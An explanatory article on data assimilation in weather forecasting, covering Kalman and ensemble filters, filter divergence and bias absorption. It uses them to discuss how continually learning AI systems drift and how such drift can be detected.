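# Overseeing AI systems whose world models update continuously from live data

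## How does a system correct its picture of the world from live data?

Data assimilation is the repeated correction of a running computer model with observations, each weighted by its expected error. Weather forecasting depends on it. A forecast model starts from an estimate of the atmosphere's current state and calculates how it will change over the coming hours and days, but errors in that estimate grow as the forecast runs on. So two or more times a day, weather centres compare the model's current picture of the atmosphere with new measurements from satellites, balloons, aircraft, ships and ground stations, adjust the picture, and run the model forward again.

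Some artificial intelligence (AI) systems now do something similar. They have a world model, an internal estimate of the state of the world and how it behaves, which data from live use keep changing after release. This makes oversight awkward because the system running today is slightly different from the one an inspector examined last month, and the data that changed it were noisy. Each correction is a fairly short calculation, and forecasters, who have run systems like this for decades, know how repeated correction fails. The model can stop responding to its data, take in a bias, or drift without anyone noticing.

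### Predict, compare, correct, predict again

The model runs forward from its last corrected state to the time of the next observations, usually six or twelve hours later. Its prediction for that time, before the new data come in, is called the *background*. For every observation, a program calculates what the instrument would have read if the background were right, and subtracts that from the actual reading to get the *innovation*. The program then adds a fraction of the innovation, called the *gain*, to the background. The result is the *analysis*, the corrected estimate from which the next forecast starts.

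Working out what an instrument should have read can be the hard part of comparing a model with live data. Satellite radiances make up over 90% of the data in global forecasting, according to *Building blocks of Data assimilation*, a University of Reading course (Fowler, 2026). A radiance is a measurement of radiation at some wavelength, and it depends on the temperature and the gases through the whole column of air under the satellite. A modelled temperature cannot be compared directly with a radiance, so the program has to calculate the radiation that the modelled column of air would give off and compare that with the measurement.

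Observations can't simply replace the model's picture, because there are too few of them. *The convergence of machine learning and data assimilation in Earth system science* (Arcucci, Healy and colleagues, 2026) calls the problem under-determined, because many different atmospheres would fit the same readings. The background narrows them down. It also carries old information to new places, so a balloon reading over Ireland yesterday has helped to shape the air that the model places over Denmark today. Bonavita (2024) said that "An analysis is not produced by observations alone!" in a lecture at the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), the intergovernmental centre that runs one of the main global forecasting systems.

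### The formula for a single temperature

With only one number to estimate, and an instrument that measures it directly, the whole correction fits on two lines:

analysis = background + K × innovation

K = B / (B + R)

K is the gain, B is the variance of the background's error, and R is the variance of the observation's error. Variance is the square of the standard deviation, which measures the typical size of the error. When the background is much less reliable than the instrument, K is close to 1 and the analysis lands near the observation, but when the instrument is much less reliable, K is close to 0 and the analysis stays near the background.

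*Basics of Data Assimilation* (Liu, 2025), a tutorial from the US National Center for Atmospheric Research, uses the morning temperature in St Andrews as an example. If a six-hour forecast gives 10 degrees with a standard deviation of 1.5, and a thermometer reads 15 with a standard deviation of 1, then the forecast error variance B is 2.25, the observation error variance R is 1, and the gain K is 2.25 / 3.25, or 0.692. The innovation, which is the reading minus the forecast, is 5 degrees. The analysis, or corrected estimate, is 10 + 0.692 × 5 = 13.46 degrees.

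The formula also gives the variance of the analysis's error, (1 − K) × B. Here that is 0.692, the same as K only because R is 1, so the standard deviation is 0.83. This is smaller than the error of either the forecast or the thermometer, which is the reason for combining them. But the calculation doesn't use the innovation, so if the thermometer had read 60 degrees, the formula would still have given an error of 0.83. The stated confidence depends only on B and R, which people or programs have to estimate. If someone had put the forecast's standard deviation at 0.5 instead of 1.5, K would have dropped to 0.2 and the analysis to 11 degrees, with the same forecast and the same thermometer.

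A single reading can also correct the forecast for places where nobody took a measurement. Liu adds Edinburgh, which has a forecast but no thermometer. When the forecast is too cold in St Andrews, it is probably too cold in Edinburgh as well, so the two errors are correlated. If the correlation were 0.6 and both forecasts had the same standard deviation, the Edinburgh forecast would rise by 0.6 × 3.46, or about 2.1 degrees. This is very useful where observations are sparse, but a wrong estimate of the correlation spreads the correction to places where it doesn't belong.

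### From one number to a billion

In the formula above, B is given. The Kalman filter, which the engineer Rudolf Kalman published in 1960, calculates B afresh in each cycle. *Ensemble-based atmospheric data assimilation* (Hamill, 2004) describes how each correction reduces the error variance by adding new information, and how each forecast then usually increases it, partly because the atmosphere amplifies small errors and partly because the model is imperfect. In the St Andrews case, the correction cuts the variance from 2.25 to 0.69. If the next forecast adds 1.56, B returns to 2.25 and the gain stays at 0.69. If the filter's designer assumes that forecasting adds no error, the gain falls to 0.41 at the next reading, then to 0.29, and keeps falling.

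According to Hamill, carrying the error estimate forward once takes 2n applications of the model for a state of n numbers, which is far too much computation for a real atmosphere. The *ensemble* Kalman filter instead runs a set of parallel forecasts from slightly different starting points and uses their disagreement, the *ensemble spread*, as the estimate of B. *The Ensemble Kalman filter* (Vetra-Carvalho, 2019) gives typical sizes of 20 to 100 forecasts for a state of about a billion variables. Because the sample is so small, the estimate of B has sampling errors.

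The third method, four-dimensional variational assimilation or 4D-Var, corrects a whole stretch of time together. It looks for the starting state whose forecast best fits all the observations in a window of several hours, each at the time when the instrument took it, while staying reasonably close to the background. "Best" has a definite meaning here. The program minimises a penalty that, for a single number x, is

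(x − background)² / 2B + (x − observation)² / 2R

and the x with the smallest penalty is exactly the analysis that the gain formula gives. What 4D-Var adds is the forecast model itself as a constraint, since every candidate has to be a sequence of weather that the model could produce. ECMWF (2025), in *Fifty years of data assimilation at ECMWF*, recounts that the centre adopted the method in 1997 with background errors taken from long-run statistics, which often misjudged the uncertainty in fast-changing weather such as a developing tropical cyclone. It later added an ensemble of parallel assimilations to estimate those errors for the weather of the day. Liu lists similar combinations at the American and British weather services, so the choice between ensembles and 4D-Var is less of a choice than it once was.

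ECMWF's *IFS Documentation* (2026), for the version that went into operation on 12 May 2026, describes two daily assimilation windows, from 09:00 to 21:00 UTC and from 21:00 to 09:00 UTC. The system runs four rounds for each window. It compares the observations with a full-resolution forecast, calculates a correction at coarser resolution to save computing time, adds the correction, and compares again. In the first round, it also screens the observations, rejecting some and thinning out others. From the second round on, a further quality check weights the remaining observations for the corrections that follow.

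*From space to forecast*, by Modigliani, Sandu and colleagues, reports that ECMWF receives around 800 million observations a day and makes about 60 million of them available for use after quality control, most of them from some 90 satellite instruments. Arcucci and colleagues put operational states at around a billion variables. With 30 million usable observations in each twelve-hour window, there are about thirty unknowns per observation, even if no two instruments measure the same thing.

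### State and parameters

Fowler writes the background as the output of a model with three inputs: the previous analysis, the parameters, and the forcing, which covers outside influences such as sunlight. The first two are easy to confuse in a system that "learns from data". An analysis gives the *state*, the system's estimate of how the world is now, such as the temperature over St Andrews. The *parameters* are the rules or weights the system uses to predict what comes next, such as the rate at which the model's clouds turn droplets into rain.

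An ordinary assimilation cycle changes the state but not the parameters. If a bad reading makes the estimate for St Andrews too warm this morning, good readings this afternoon will pull it back, at least if the gain is reasonable. But if the rain rate, a parameter, is wrong, every forecast drifts in the same direction as soon as it leaves the analysis, and the observations have to correct the error again in each cycle.

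A system can use the same mathematics to estimate its model's parameters as well as the current state. Blayo (2025), in *An introduction to data assimilation*, lists these as separate aims, with state estimation used for forecasting and parameter estimation for tuning the model. *Machine Learning, Deepest Learning* (2017) treats unknown parameters and unobserved parts of the state as joint targets of the same calculation. *Bayesian inference of chaotic dynamics* (2020) also estimates the weights of a learned model together with the states of the system it imitates, using partial and noisy observations. Estimating both makes the source of an error ambiguous. If a forecast is too cold, its starting state may have been too cold or the model's clouds may reflect too much sunlight, and a single innovation is not enough to tell which.

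ECMWF also runs the Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System, a deep-learning model that went into operation on 25 February 2025. The model still needs an estimate of the current atmosphere from data assimilation before it can forecast anything (Dance, 2025). Each forecast therefore starts from a state that live data have just corrected, while the model's weights come from earlier training on past weather. One could fairly describe this model as AI with a continuously updated picture of the world, yet it would respond to a given starting state tomorrow just as it does today.

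### Where an AI agent can keep what it picks up

An AI agent is a system that carries out tasks by taking actions such as running code, searching the web or moving a robot arm. Agents are now usually built around a language model. Live data can change an agent in three places.

The most temporary part of a system's world model is its estimate of its surroundings. A warehouse robot keeps a map of where the pallets are, and a coding agent keeps a running record of which tests currently fail. In an agent built on a language model, much of this estimate sits in the context window, the text that the model processes at one time. The estimate is lost when the task ends and the operator clears the window. Forecasters would call this estimate a state, and updating it is close to what a weather centre does every twelve hours.

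Stored memory lasts longer. The agent writes notes to a file or database and reads them back in later sessions, as some coding agents already do. A note can record what forecasters call state, or it can act more like a parameter. "The customer's office has moved to Leeds" is state. "Never ask this customer for a second confirmation" is a rule of conduct, and it works much like a parameter as long as the agent reads it at the start of each session. Both may sit in the same file, and a program that counts changes to the file will not tell them apart.

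A developer can also keep training the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds to any input, on data from live use, such as conversations, users' ratings, and records of which tasks succeeded. The weights are parameters, without much qualification. They are also the hardest of the three to inspect. A person can read a bad note and delete it, but a bad lesson in the weights is spread over many small numerical changes. The dependable way to remove it is to go back to an earlier *checkpoint*, a saved version of the weights, which also discards the good lessons learned since then.

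*Continual learning* means lasting updates to an AI system during deployment, in its weights or in its stored memory. Even a plain text file of notes qualifies, because it changes what the agent does next week, which is what matters to someone responsible for the agent's behaviour. The robot's map is not a lasting update if the operator wipes it at the end of the shift.

The usual alternative is a model frozen between releases. The developer trains and tests it, then ships a checkpoint whose weights stay the same until the next version replaces them. A frozen model can be badly out of date, and it will repeat the same mistake with every user until somebody retrains it. But its test results still apply after release, because the weights that passed in March are the weights running in June. If a system learns continually, the March results describe an earlier version, and someone has to find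 out how similar the June version still is. An agent that keeps a memory can also change after testing, even if its weights are frozen.

### Matching the two vocabularies

The likeness between the fields is more than a figure of speech. Geer (2020), in *Learning earth system models from observations*, an ECMWF memorandum, describes machine learning and data assimilation as inverse methods that fit within one probabilistic framework: both work backwards from data to whatever produced the data. The simplest case makes the point. Take a model with a single weight, which is also its prediction, and train it by gradient descent, the standard method of moving weights in the direction that reduces the error. With half the squared error as the measure, one step is

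new weight = old weight + learning rate × (observation − old weight)

which is the analysis equation with a different name for K. Given the St Andrews numbers and a learning rate of 0.692, the weight moves from 10 to 13.46.

As a first approximation, then, the terms line up like this:

| In forecasting | In an AI system that learns from live use |
|---|---|
| State | Current estimate of the surroundings; facts in stored memory |
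| Parameters | Weights; standing rules in stored memory |
| Background | The model's prediction before the outcome is known |
| Innovation | Prediction error, or feedback from a user |
| Gain | Learning rate |
| Analysis | The updated estimate, memory or weights |
| Ensemble spread | Disagreement among several models or several runs |

User feedback is the loosest match, because a rating records whether somebody liked an answer rather than measuring the world.

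*Online Natural Gradient as a Kalman Filter* (Ollivier, 2017) proved that one form of training, natural gradient descent, gives exactly the same updates as an extended (nonlinear) Kalman filter that estimates fixed parameters from successive observations. The natural gradient scales each step according to how strongly each parameter affects the model's predictions. In the basic case, the learning rate after t observations is 1/(t + 1), so later examples count for less and less, much as the gain in St Andrews shrank when forecasting added no error. Keeping the learning rate higher, or constant, corresponds to a filter with fading memory, in which old observations gradually lose their weight.

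Ollivier notes that the correspondence runs one way. It covers the Kalman filter when it is used to estimate fixed parameters, but not when it is used to track a changing state, which is most of what a weather centre uses it for. Neither method scales well to large neural networks, so developers use approximations that take less computation. They also tend to choose a learning rate by trying several and keeping one that trains well, whereas a forecaster's gain comes from explicit estimates of B and R that others can check.

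## Why does a corrected model stop listening to its data?

A filter that underestimates its own error gives new observations too little weight, and the problem tends to reinforce itself. Small corrections let the true error grow, while the reported error can keep shrinking because it is calculated without the innovations (the differences between the observations and the filter's predictions). *Filter divergence* is the growth of the true error far beyond the reported error.

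### A constant model of a rising quantity

Suppose a filter estimates a single number from readings whose error variance R is 1. Its designer assumed that the true value is constant and that the model has no error, but the true value rises by 0.1 at every step. The filter starts with no information, so the first reading gets a gain of 1, the second 1/2, the third 1/3 and the hundredth 1/100. This makes the estimate a plain average of all the readings so far.

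An average is a very good estimate of a constant but always lags behind a rising value. After 100 steps, the true value is 10 and the average of all the true values is 5.05. The estimate is therefore about 4.95 too low, while the filter's reported standard deviation is 0.1.

| Readings so far | Gain | Reported error | True error (average) | Latest innovation (average) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.32 | 0.45 | 0.5 |
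| 20 | 0.05 | 0.22 | 0.95 | 1.0 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 4.95 | 5.0 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.03 | 49.95 | 50 |

The true error overtakes the reported error at the ninth reading. From then on, each reading lowers the reported error while the true error keeps growing. The estimate still moves, but half as fast as the true value. The falling learning rate in Ollivier's basic case would cause the same kind of lag in a changing world. This is a separate problem from some neural networks losing the ability to learn.

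The usual remedy is to assume that the model is imperfect. Before each correction, the filter adds a fixed amount of variance, called *process noise* (Q), to B. If Q is 0.01, B settles at about 0.105, where each correction removes as much variance as each forecast adds. The gain settles near 0.095, and the lag stops growing at about 0.95.

This is much better than 4.95, but the filter now reports an error of 0.31, so the true error is still three times the reported one. The designer has the step size right, since Q is 0.01, the square of 0.1. But Q describes random steps, which are as likely to go down as up and so partly cancel out, while the steps in a steady rise all add up. Raising Q to about 0.044 would make the lag and the reported error equal, at 0.43. If the filter also estimated the rate of rise, the lag would eventually disappear, but somebody would first have to suspect a trend.

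### Orbits in the 1960s

Engineers ran into divergence when they used the Kalman filter to work out spacecraft orbits from tracking data. Jazwinski and Bailie (1967), in *Adaptive Filtering*, a report for NASA, described it as a growth in the residuals, their word for innovations. They often traced the problem to inaccurate equations of motion. More accurate equations were the obvious solution but were often impractical. Nishimura (1970), in *Modeling Errors in Kalman Filters*, gives some idea why. On a flight to Mars of about 200 days, sunlight pushes on the spacecraft, meteoroids hit it and fuel leaks out, all of which are hard to describe with reliable statistics.

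Jazwinski and Bailie treated the missing forces as random noise and chose Q to make the residuals consistent with their predicted statistics. Their filter was adaptive because Q, and with it the gain, rose when the residuals were too large for the reported error. *Adaptive filtering* (Jazwinski, 1969) presented the method as a way to prevent divergence in orbit determination.

In the worked case, suppose an adaptive filter replaced the old one at the hundredth reading, where the innovation was 5. The squared innovation is 25, but the old filter predicted a variance of about 1. For process noise to account for the difference, Q would have to be about 24, which would raise the gain to 0.96. The lag would nearly vanish in one step, but the estimate would also absorb almost all the noise in that reading. Estimating Q from several residuals is safer, though the filter then reacts more slowly.

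Another approach was to discard old data. *Suboptimal Filtering* (Jazwinski, Schmidt and colleagues, 1968) included a limited-memory filter among its methods for NASA. If the filter in the worked case averaged only its last 20 readings, the lag would stay at 0.95, the same as with a Q of 0.01.

*Divergence of the Kalman filter* (Fitzgerald, 1971) distinguishes "true" from "apparent" divergence. In true divergence the error grows without limit, as in the worked case without process noise. In apparent divergence it levels off, but well above the error the filter reports, as when Q is 0.01. The paper also shows that assuming more process noise may or may not cure the problem. For example, if the rise in the worked case kept speeding up, the lag would grow without limit at any fixed gain below 1.

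Nishimura proved that a filter's reported variance will never be lower than the actual one if the equations for the motion and the measurements are right and the designer sets the initial variance, Q and R no lower than their true values. Assuming plenty of noise can therefore keep the filter from understating its error, but it doesn't guarantee that the error will be small. In Nishimura's example of a spacecraft tracked by its distance, the filter performed badly when the assumed variance of the initial speed was either half or ten times the true value.

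The worked case does not meet Nishimura's condition. Its true process noise is zero, so a Q of 0.01 is larger than it needs to be, but the filter's error estimate is still too low because the equation of motion is wrong.

### Too few forecasts

An ensemble filter can understate its error even when its model is perfect. Whitaker and Hamill (2002) showed this with one variable in *Ensemble Data Assimilation without Perturbed Observations*. They set the error variances of the forecast and the observation to 1, so the correct variance after the observation is 0.5. Then they drew five ensemble members at random, calculated the filter's estimate of that variance, and repeated this a million times. The average estimate was about 0.44.

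The ensemble's estimates of B were right on average, so the shortfall came from the formula. When R is 1, the analysis variance is B / (B + 1), which rises more slowly as B grows. If one ensemble estimates B as 0.5 and another as 1.5, the filter computes analysis variances of 0.33 and 0.6. These average 0.47, although the average B of 1 should give 0.5. The sampling errors also make the gain wrong, so the actual error is larger than 0.5 on average. Since the next forecast starts from an ensemble that is already too narrow, the shortfall can build up from cycle to cycle.

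Yang and DelSole (2009), in *The diffuse ensemble filter*, call the result *ensemble collapse*, in which the spread shrinks until the observations have almost no effect on the filter's estimate. They also point to a second cause. An ordinary ensemble filter can correct the state only in directions in which its members differ. Fifty members differ in at most 49 independent directions, a tiny fraction of those in which a weather model's state can vary. In every other direction, the filter assigns the forecast zero error, so it makes no correction, however many observations conflict with the forecast.

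In practice an ensemble may cover even fewer directions, because the model's dynamics tend to align its members. Gottwald and Majda (2013), in *A mechanism for catastrophic filter divergence in data assimilation*, ran a six-member ensemble of a chaotic model with five variables. The model's motion filled about four dimensions, but the ensemble varied in only about two, even while it was still tracking the true state.

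Screening can make a collapse worse. If a program discards readings too far from the background, and sets that limit from the ensemble spread, a collapsed ensemble will make good readings look faulty.

### Inflation and localization

*Inflation* widens the ensemble before the program combines it with the observations. The program multiplies each member's distance from the ensemble average by a factor slightly above 1, then calculates the gain as usual. If three forecasts are 9, 10 and 11 degrees, a factor of 1.1 changes them to 8.9, 10 and 11.1. The variance rises from 1 to 1.21 and, with R at 1, the gain rises from 0.50 to 0.55. Additive inflation instead adds a fixed amount of variance, or random noise, to the members.

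People usually find the inflation factor by trial and error. *Data assimilation for estimating time-varying reproduction numbers*, which applies these methods to epidemics, also describes an adaptive version that widens the ensemble when forecasts keep missing the observations by more than expected from their spread. Jazwinski and Bailie did something similar with Q.

Inflation can make the ensemble too wide where observations are scarce. A factor of 1.1 applied each cycle widens the ensemble nearly sevenfold over 20 cycles unless the observations or the model narrow it again. Inflation also can't create spread in a direction where all the members agree, because it only multiplies the existing spread, which is zero. Yang and DelSole found that inflation alone failed to prevent collapse when the ensemble was small enough.

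*Localization* removes correlations that exist only by chance. In an ensemble of 50, the temperatures of two unrelated places typically have a correlation of about 0.14, positive or negative. The reading in St Andrews raised the local forecast by 3.46 degrees, so without localization it might also shift the forecast for Sydney by half a degree. Over millions of observations, these false corrections add a lot of noise to the analysis, and each one lowers the reported error.

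To localize, the designer chooses a radius. The program measures the distance between each observation and each model variable, and multiplies their estimated covariance (the correlation times both standard deviations) by a weight that falls from 1 at zero distance to 0 at the radius. It then calculates the gain from the weighted covariances. Some filters instead increase an observation's assumed error with distance, which has much the same effect.

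*Divergence of the Ensemble Transform Kalman Filter (LETKF) by Nonlocal Observations*, a 2020 paper from the German weather service and the French institute INRIA, describes a small test that used 10 ensemble members for a ring of 80 variables, with an additive inflation factor of 0.1. The nominal radius was 10 grid points, but the weights near the edge were so small that it was effectively closer to 7.

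Localization, unlike inflation, lets the filter correct the state in new directions, since distant regions no longer have to change together. Yang and DelSole note that most users still add inflation, because localization alone can leave the variances too low.

Localization also removes real long-distance correlations. Some observations have no single location from which to measure a distance. For a satellite radiance, for example, the designer has to pick a height. In the 2020 experiments, adding an observation that covered a wide area made the forecasts worse at some points and better at others, even though the forecast model was perfect.

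Theory hasn't caught up with practice here. Majda and Tong (2016), in *Performance of Ensemble Kalman filters in large dimensions*, called it "a genuine mystery" why filters with these adjustments perform so well. Chen, Sun and Wang (2024), in *High Dimensional Ensemble Kalman Filter*, wrote that results on the statistical properties of these widely used methods were still generally lacking. Settings are chosen mostly because they have worked so far, which is some reason to test them again when the model or the observations change.

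### When the gain is too high

Too much inflation, or too high a Q, leads to the opposite error, in which the system follows the noise in its data. In the worked case, with the truth still rising by 0.1 per step, a fixed gain gives these errors:

| Gain | Lag behind the truth | Error from noise | Combined error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.095 | 0.95 | 0.22 | 0.98 |
| 0.28 | 0.26 | 0.40 | 0.48 |
| 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.58 | 0.59 |
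| 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

The best gain is about 0.28. At a gain of 0.9, the lag is almost gone, but the estimate is barely better than a single reading, which has an error of 1. The filter's reported error of about 0.95 is about right, so the filter hasn't diverged in the sense of being overconfident. The best gain depends on how fast the true value is rising, which the designer usually doesn't know.

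Some recent filters limit both errors. *Safe-RTSKF*, a 2026 design for sensors in strongly nonlinear systems, caps the gain, damps each update, and keeps the reported uncertainty from becoming too small or too large. These limits are also settings that someone has to choose.

### Estimates that run to infinity

In ordinary divergence, the estimate is wrong but usually still looks like a possible state of the world. In *catastrophic filter divergence*, the estimates grow too large for the computer to represent, even though the true system stays within fixed bounds and the model would too if it ran without corrections.

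Gottwald and Majda observed one of their model's five variables, with an observation error variance of 0.01, and used the filter to estimate the other four. The filter tracked the truth well at first, but then its error rose to about 18, roughly the distance between two unrelated states of the model. A little later, its estimates grew without bound.

The numerical breakdown has been traced to corrections of unobserved variables. The gain for such a variable is its covariance with the observed variable, divided by the sum of the observed variable's forecast variance (B) and the observation error variance (R). Suppose a collapsed ensemble gives a B of 0.01 and a false covariance of 0.05. If R is also 0.01, the gain is 2.5, so an observation that differs from the forecast by 0.4 moves the unobserved variable by a full unit. With an R of 1, the gain would be only about 0.05. Such large corrections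 put the analysis in a state that the real system would never reach. The model then moves back toward realistic values so abruptly that its numerical calculation breaks down.

This makes very accurate observations dangerous when there are few of them, whereas ordinary divergence gets worse with noisy observations. Gottwald and Majda note that weather models have also blown up when the assumed observation errors were too small. In their own experiments, an ensemble of 400 members prevented blow-ups, as did tight localization. Moderate inflation made them rarer, but too much made them far more common because it also magnified the false covariances.

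The blow-ups followed the pattern of random events with a constant probability per cycle. With one set of intervals between observations, they came after 3,324 cycles on average. A filter that had already run for 3,000 cycles was therefore no safer on the next one than a filter that had just started, which is worrying for anyone who relies on a good track record.

The breakdown in those experiments was numerical, but *Data assimilation for high dimensional nonlinear forecast problems* (Kelly, Majda and colleagues, 2015) presents a proof by Kelly, Majda and Tong that the correction step can cause catastrophic divergence by itself. A better numerical method therefore may not prevent it. The model in the proof has two variables, x and y. At each step it rotates the point (x, y) about the origin, shrinks its distance from the origin, and rounds it to a grid on which x is a whole number and y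 is an odd multiple of a small number ε. The shrinking keeps the model bounded. The true state stays at the origin, and the filter has two ensemble members.

Rounding tends to leave both members with the same x, and with y at +ε and −ε. Suppose their shared x is 10, when the truth is 0. The cycle then goes as follows, leaving out the observation noise:

1. The members agree on x, so the ensemble spread for x is zero and the filter makes no correction to it, even though one of the observations measures x directly.
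2. The other observation measures x/ε² + y. It differs from the forecast by about −10/ε², and the filter can only respond by changing y.
3. The ensemble variance of y is 2ε², so with R at 1 the gain for y is close to 2ε². The correction moves y by about −20.
4. The analysis is now near (10, −20), which is 22 units from the truth instead of 10.
5. The model rotates both members back towards the x-axis and rounds them to a shared x again, further out than before.

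Even if the model shrinks the distance by 10% at each step, the error roughly doubles in every cycle. Kelly, Majda and Tong proved that, with suitable parameters, the estimates grow exponentially for any chosen length of time, with a probability as close to 1 as desired. They designed the model to produce this failure, so we can't infer from the theorem how often real filters fail this way. But it does show that a bounded model and a sound numerical method are not enough to keep a filter bounded.

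Tong, Majda and Kelly (2015) proved in *Nonlinear stability and ergodicity of ensemble based Kalman filters* that an ensemble Kalman filter's estimates stay bounded if every part of the state is observed and the model loses energy fast enough. There is no such general guarantee when observations are sparse.

The companion paper *Nonlinear stability of the ensemble Kalman filter with adaptive covariance inflation* (Tong, Majda and Kelly, 2015) proposed a remedy that also covers sparse observations. Its filter tracks two numbers: how far the members' predictions are from the observations, and how strongly the ensemble links observed variables to unobserved ones. When either number passes a set threshold, the filter adds inflation, and adds more as the numbers grow. Otherwise it runs as usual. Tong, Majda and Kelly proved that this keeps the estimates bounded if the model itself loses energy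 over time. Constant inflation does not guarantee this. But a bounded estimate can still be wrong, and the evidence that their filter is also more accurate comes from numerical tests.

### What the innovations can reveal

The true state is never available for comparison, so the main evidence of divergence comes from the innovations. If B and R are right, the innovations should average zero, have a variance of B + R, and show no pattern from one to the next. *An Adaptive Multi-Dimensional Vehicle Driving State Observer*, which describes a filter design for cars, checks for such a pattern and treats a correlation above 0.4 between innovations as a sign of divergence.

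By the hundredth reading in the worked case, the innovations average 5, against a predicted standard deviation of about 1, so anyone who checked would notice the problem. At the twentieth reading, the average innovation is only 1, so a single one looks normal even though the true error is already more than four times the reported error. Detecting the problem this early requires averaging several innovations. Those from the 11th to the 20th reading average about 0.78, while an average of ten should typically be within about 0.33 of zero.

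With a Q of 0.01, the average innovation settles at 1.05, equal to its predicted standard deviation. A check of individual readings would probably never raise an alarm, but the average over 100 readings is ten times larger than chance would explain.

The size of the innovations can only be used to check the sum of B and R. For example, B = 0.1 and R = 1 predict the same variance as B = 1 and R = 0.1, but the gain is 0.09 in the first case and 0.91 in the second. The order of the innovations can help tell these cases apart, because their signs tend to stay the same for a long time if the gain is too low and to alternate if it is too high.

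Screening can hide the evidence that an estimate is wrong. Suppose that, at the hundredth reading, a program discards anything more than three predicted standard deviations from the background. It would reject about 98% of readings and keep the few that happened to agree best with the wrong estimate. Anyone who monitored only the accepted readings would see much smaller innovations than the instrument was producing, so the check has to include the number of rejections.

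A variable that no instrument observes, directly or indirectly, has no innovations. Its estimate can become badly wrong while every available check looks normal, and an ensemble that has collapsed in that direction will show almost no uncertainty about it. Small innovations are also weak evidence of accuracy when the observations have a systematic error, because a filter that follows them closely will have the same error.

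## How does a correction scheme take in a bias instead of removing it?

Random errors partly cancel when a system combines many readings, because some are too high and others too low. A *bias* is a systematic error. If a thermometer always reads one degree too warm, taking more readings from it won't reduce the error. Standard correction methods assume that errors are random, so they pass part of any bias into the corrected estimate. Other methods estimate the bias and subtract it, but they can attribute it to the wrong source and make the estimate worse. The term *bias absorption* covers both outcomes.

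Biases are common in weather data. Dee's *Bias and data assimilation* mentions balloon thermometers that the sun heats at high altitude, ground stations whose elevations are recorded inaccurately, and satellite instruments whose biases are often larger than the useful signal. Models have biases too, partly because they simplify clouds and moist air.

### A weighted average of two biases

The effect of a bias follows from the gain formula, analysis = background + K × innovation. Subtracting the true value from both sides gives

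analysis error = K × observation error + (1 − K) × background error

Over many cycles with the same gain, the random parts of these errors average out and the systematic parts remain:

analysis bias = K × observation bias + (1 − K) × background bias

If the thermometer in St Andrews always read 1 degree too warm and the forecast had no bias, the gain of 0.692 would make the analysis about 0.69 degrees too warm on average. The filter would still report a standard deviation of 0.83, because its error formula has no term for bias.

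A gain between 0 and 1 takes in part of the observation's bias and part of the background's. A gain of 0 excludes the observation's bias but keeps all of the background's, and a gain of 1 does the reverse. If the two biases have opposite signs, some gain will make them cancel, but finding it requires knowing both biases, and with that knowledge you could subtract each bias directly.

Adjusting the gain to reduce a bias also lets in more noise. Dee gives the example of an unbiased observation and a background whose bias is as large as the random error in each. With all three set to 1, the errors are:

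| Gain | Bias in the analysis | Random error | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.87 |
| 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.75 | 0.82 |
| 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

A gain of 2/3 gives the smallest total error but leaves a third of the bias in place. One way to get that gain is to add the square of the background's bias to B, which raises B from 1 to 2. This requires an estimate of the bias's size but not its sign. *On the robustness of methods to account for background bias* (Fowler, 2024) compares inflating B in this way with subtracting the estimated bias. Subtraction is better if the estimate is exact. In idealised tests, inflation was much less sensitive to errors in the estimate, but more sensitive to biases in the observations because it gives the observations more weight.

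### What the average innovation can show

Without the true state, forecasters can't measure the bias in the analysis, but they can measure the average innovation:

average innovation = observation bias − background bias

This is a single number that depends on two unknowns. With a gain of 0.5, all of these cases produce the same average innovation:

| Observation bias | Background bias | Average innovation | Bias in the analysis |
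|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | −1 | 0.5 |
| −1 | 0 | −1 | −0.5 |
| −0.5 | 0.5 | −1 | 0 |
| 2 | 3 | −1 | 2.5 |

More readings from the same instrument would only measure the −1 more precisely. If both biases were 2, the average innovation would be zero and nothing would look wrong. The same ambiguity arises when an AI system's predictions differ systematically from its users' ratings.

The average correction to the background is the gain times the average innovation, so it is no more informative than the average innovation. Dee examined these average corrections in ERA-40, an ECMWF reconstruction of past weather. For August 2002, they exceeded 1 degree in parts of the stratosphere, which was clear evidence of bias. Model errors were probably the main cause, but the observations available there were also biased.

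Finding the source of a bias requires outside information or assumptions. Dee writes in *Detection and correction of model bias during data assimilation* that it is reasonable to suspect the model when several independent observing systems show similar large-scale biases that a known weakness of the model would explain. A change in one instrument's average innovation suggests a fault in that instrument.

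Tony McNally of ECMWF used the pattern of innovations in this way for a satellite channel that measures temperature high in the stratosphere. The average innovation varied with the seasons by about 3 degrees, in opposite directions in the two hemispheres. This strongly suggested that the bias came from the model, and a comparison with independent research data confirmed it.

### Estimating an instrument's bias along with the weather

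ECMWF used to estimate satellite biases in a separate, largely manual procedure. Staff compared past satellite observations with the model's background forecast near balloon stations, where that forecast was likely to be most accurate, and stored the results in files that the assimilation system read. They had to repeat this when an instrument aged or the model changed.

*Variational bias correction*, or VarBC, makes the bias one of the unknowns in the analysis. The US National Centers for Environmental Prediction introduced it in the 1990s, and ECMWF later built its own version. For one temperature x and one observation bias b, the program minimises

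(x − background)² / 2B + (b − previous b)² / 2V + (observation − b − x)² / 2R

The first and last terms are the usual ones, except that the program subtracts b from the observation. The middle term keeps b close to its estimate from the previous cycle, and V is the assumed error variance of that estimate. The bias estimate changes slowly when V is small and follows the latest data when V is large.

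The solution divides the innovation in proportion to the three variances. If B and R are 1 and V is 0.5, an innovation of −1 lowers the temperature estimate by 0.4 and the bias estimate by 0.2. The program treats the remaining 0.4 as random error in the reading.

A real satellite's bias varies with the weather below it, so the program estimates several coefficients for each channel (a band of wavelengths that the instrument measures). One coefficient is a constant, and the others multiply quantities such as the surface temperature or the thickness of a layer of air. The program uses the same coefficients for all of a channel's readings worldwide, so it estimates a handful of numbers from thousands of observations.

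In *Variational bias correction of radiance data in the ECMWF system*, Dee sets the constraint by choosing how many new observations the previous estimate should count as. Suppose that number is 10,000 and, for simplicity, that the state is already known. The estimate for a channel with 5,000 new readings per cycle would then move a third of the way toward the new data each cycle. The estimate for a cloudy channel with 300 usable readings would move only 3% of the way, and would take about 23 cycles, or nearly twelve days, to get halfway. The slower response is deliberate, because a few local patches of data shouldn't determine a global correction.

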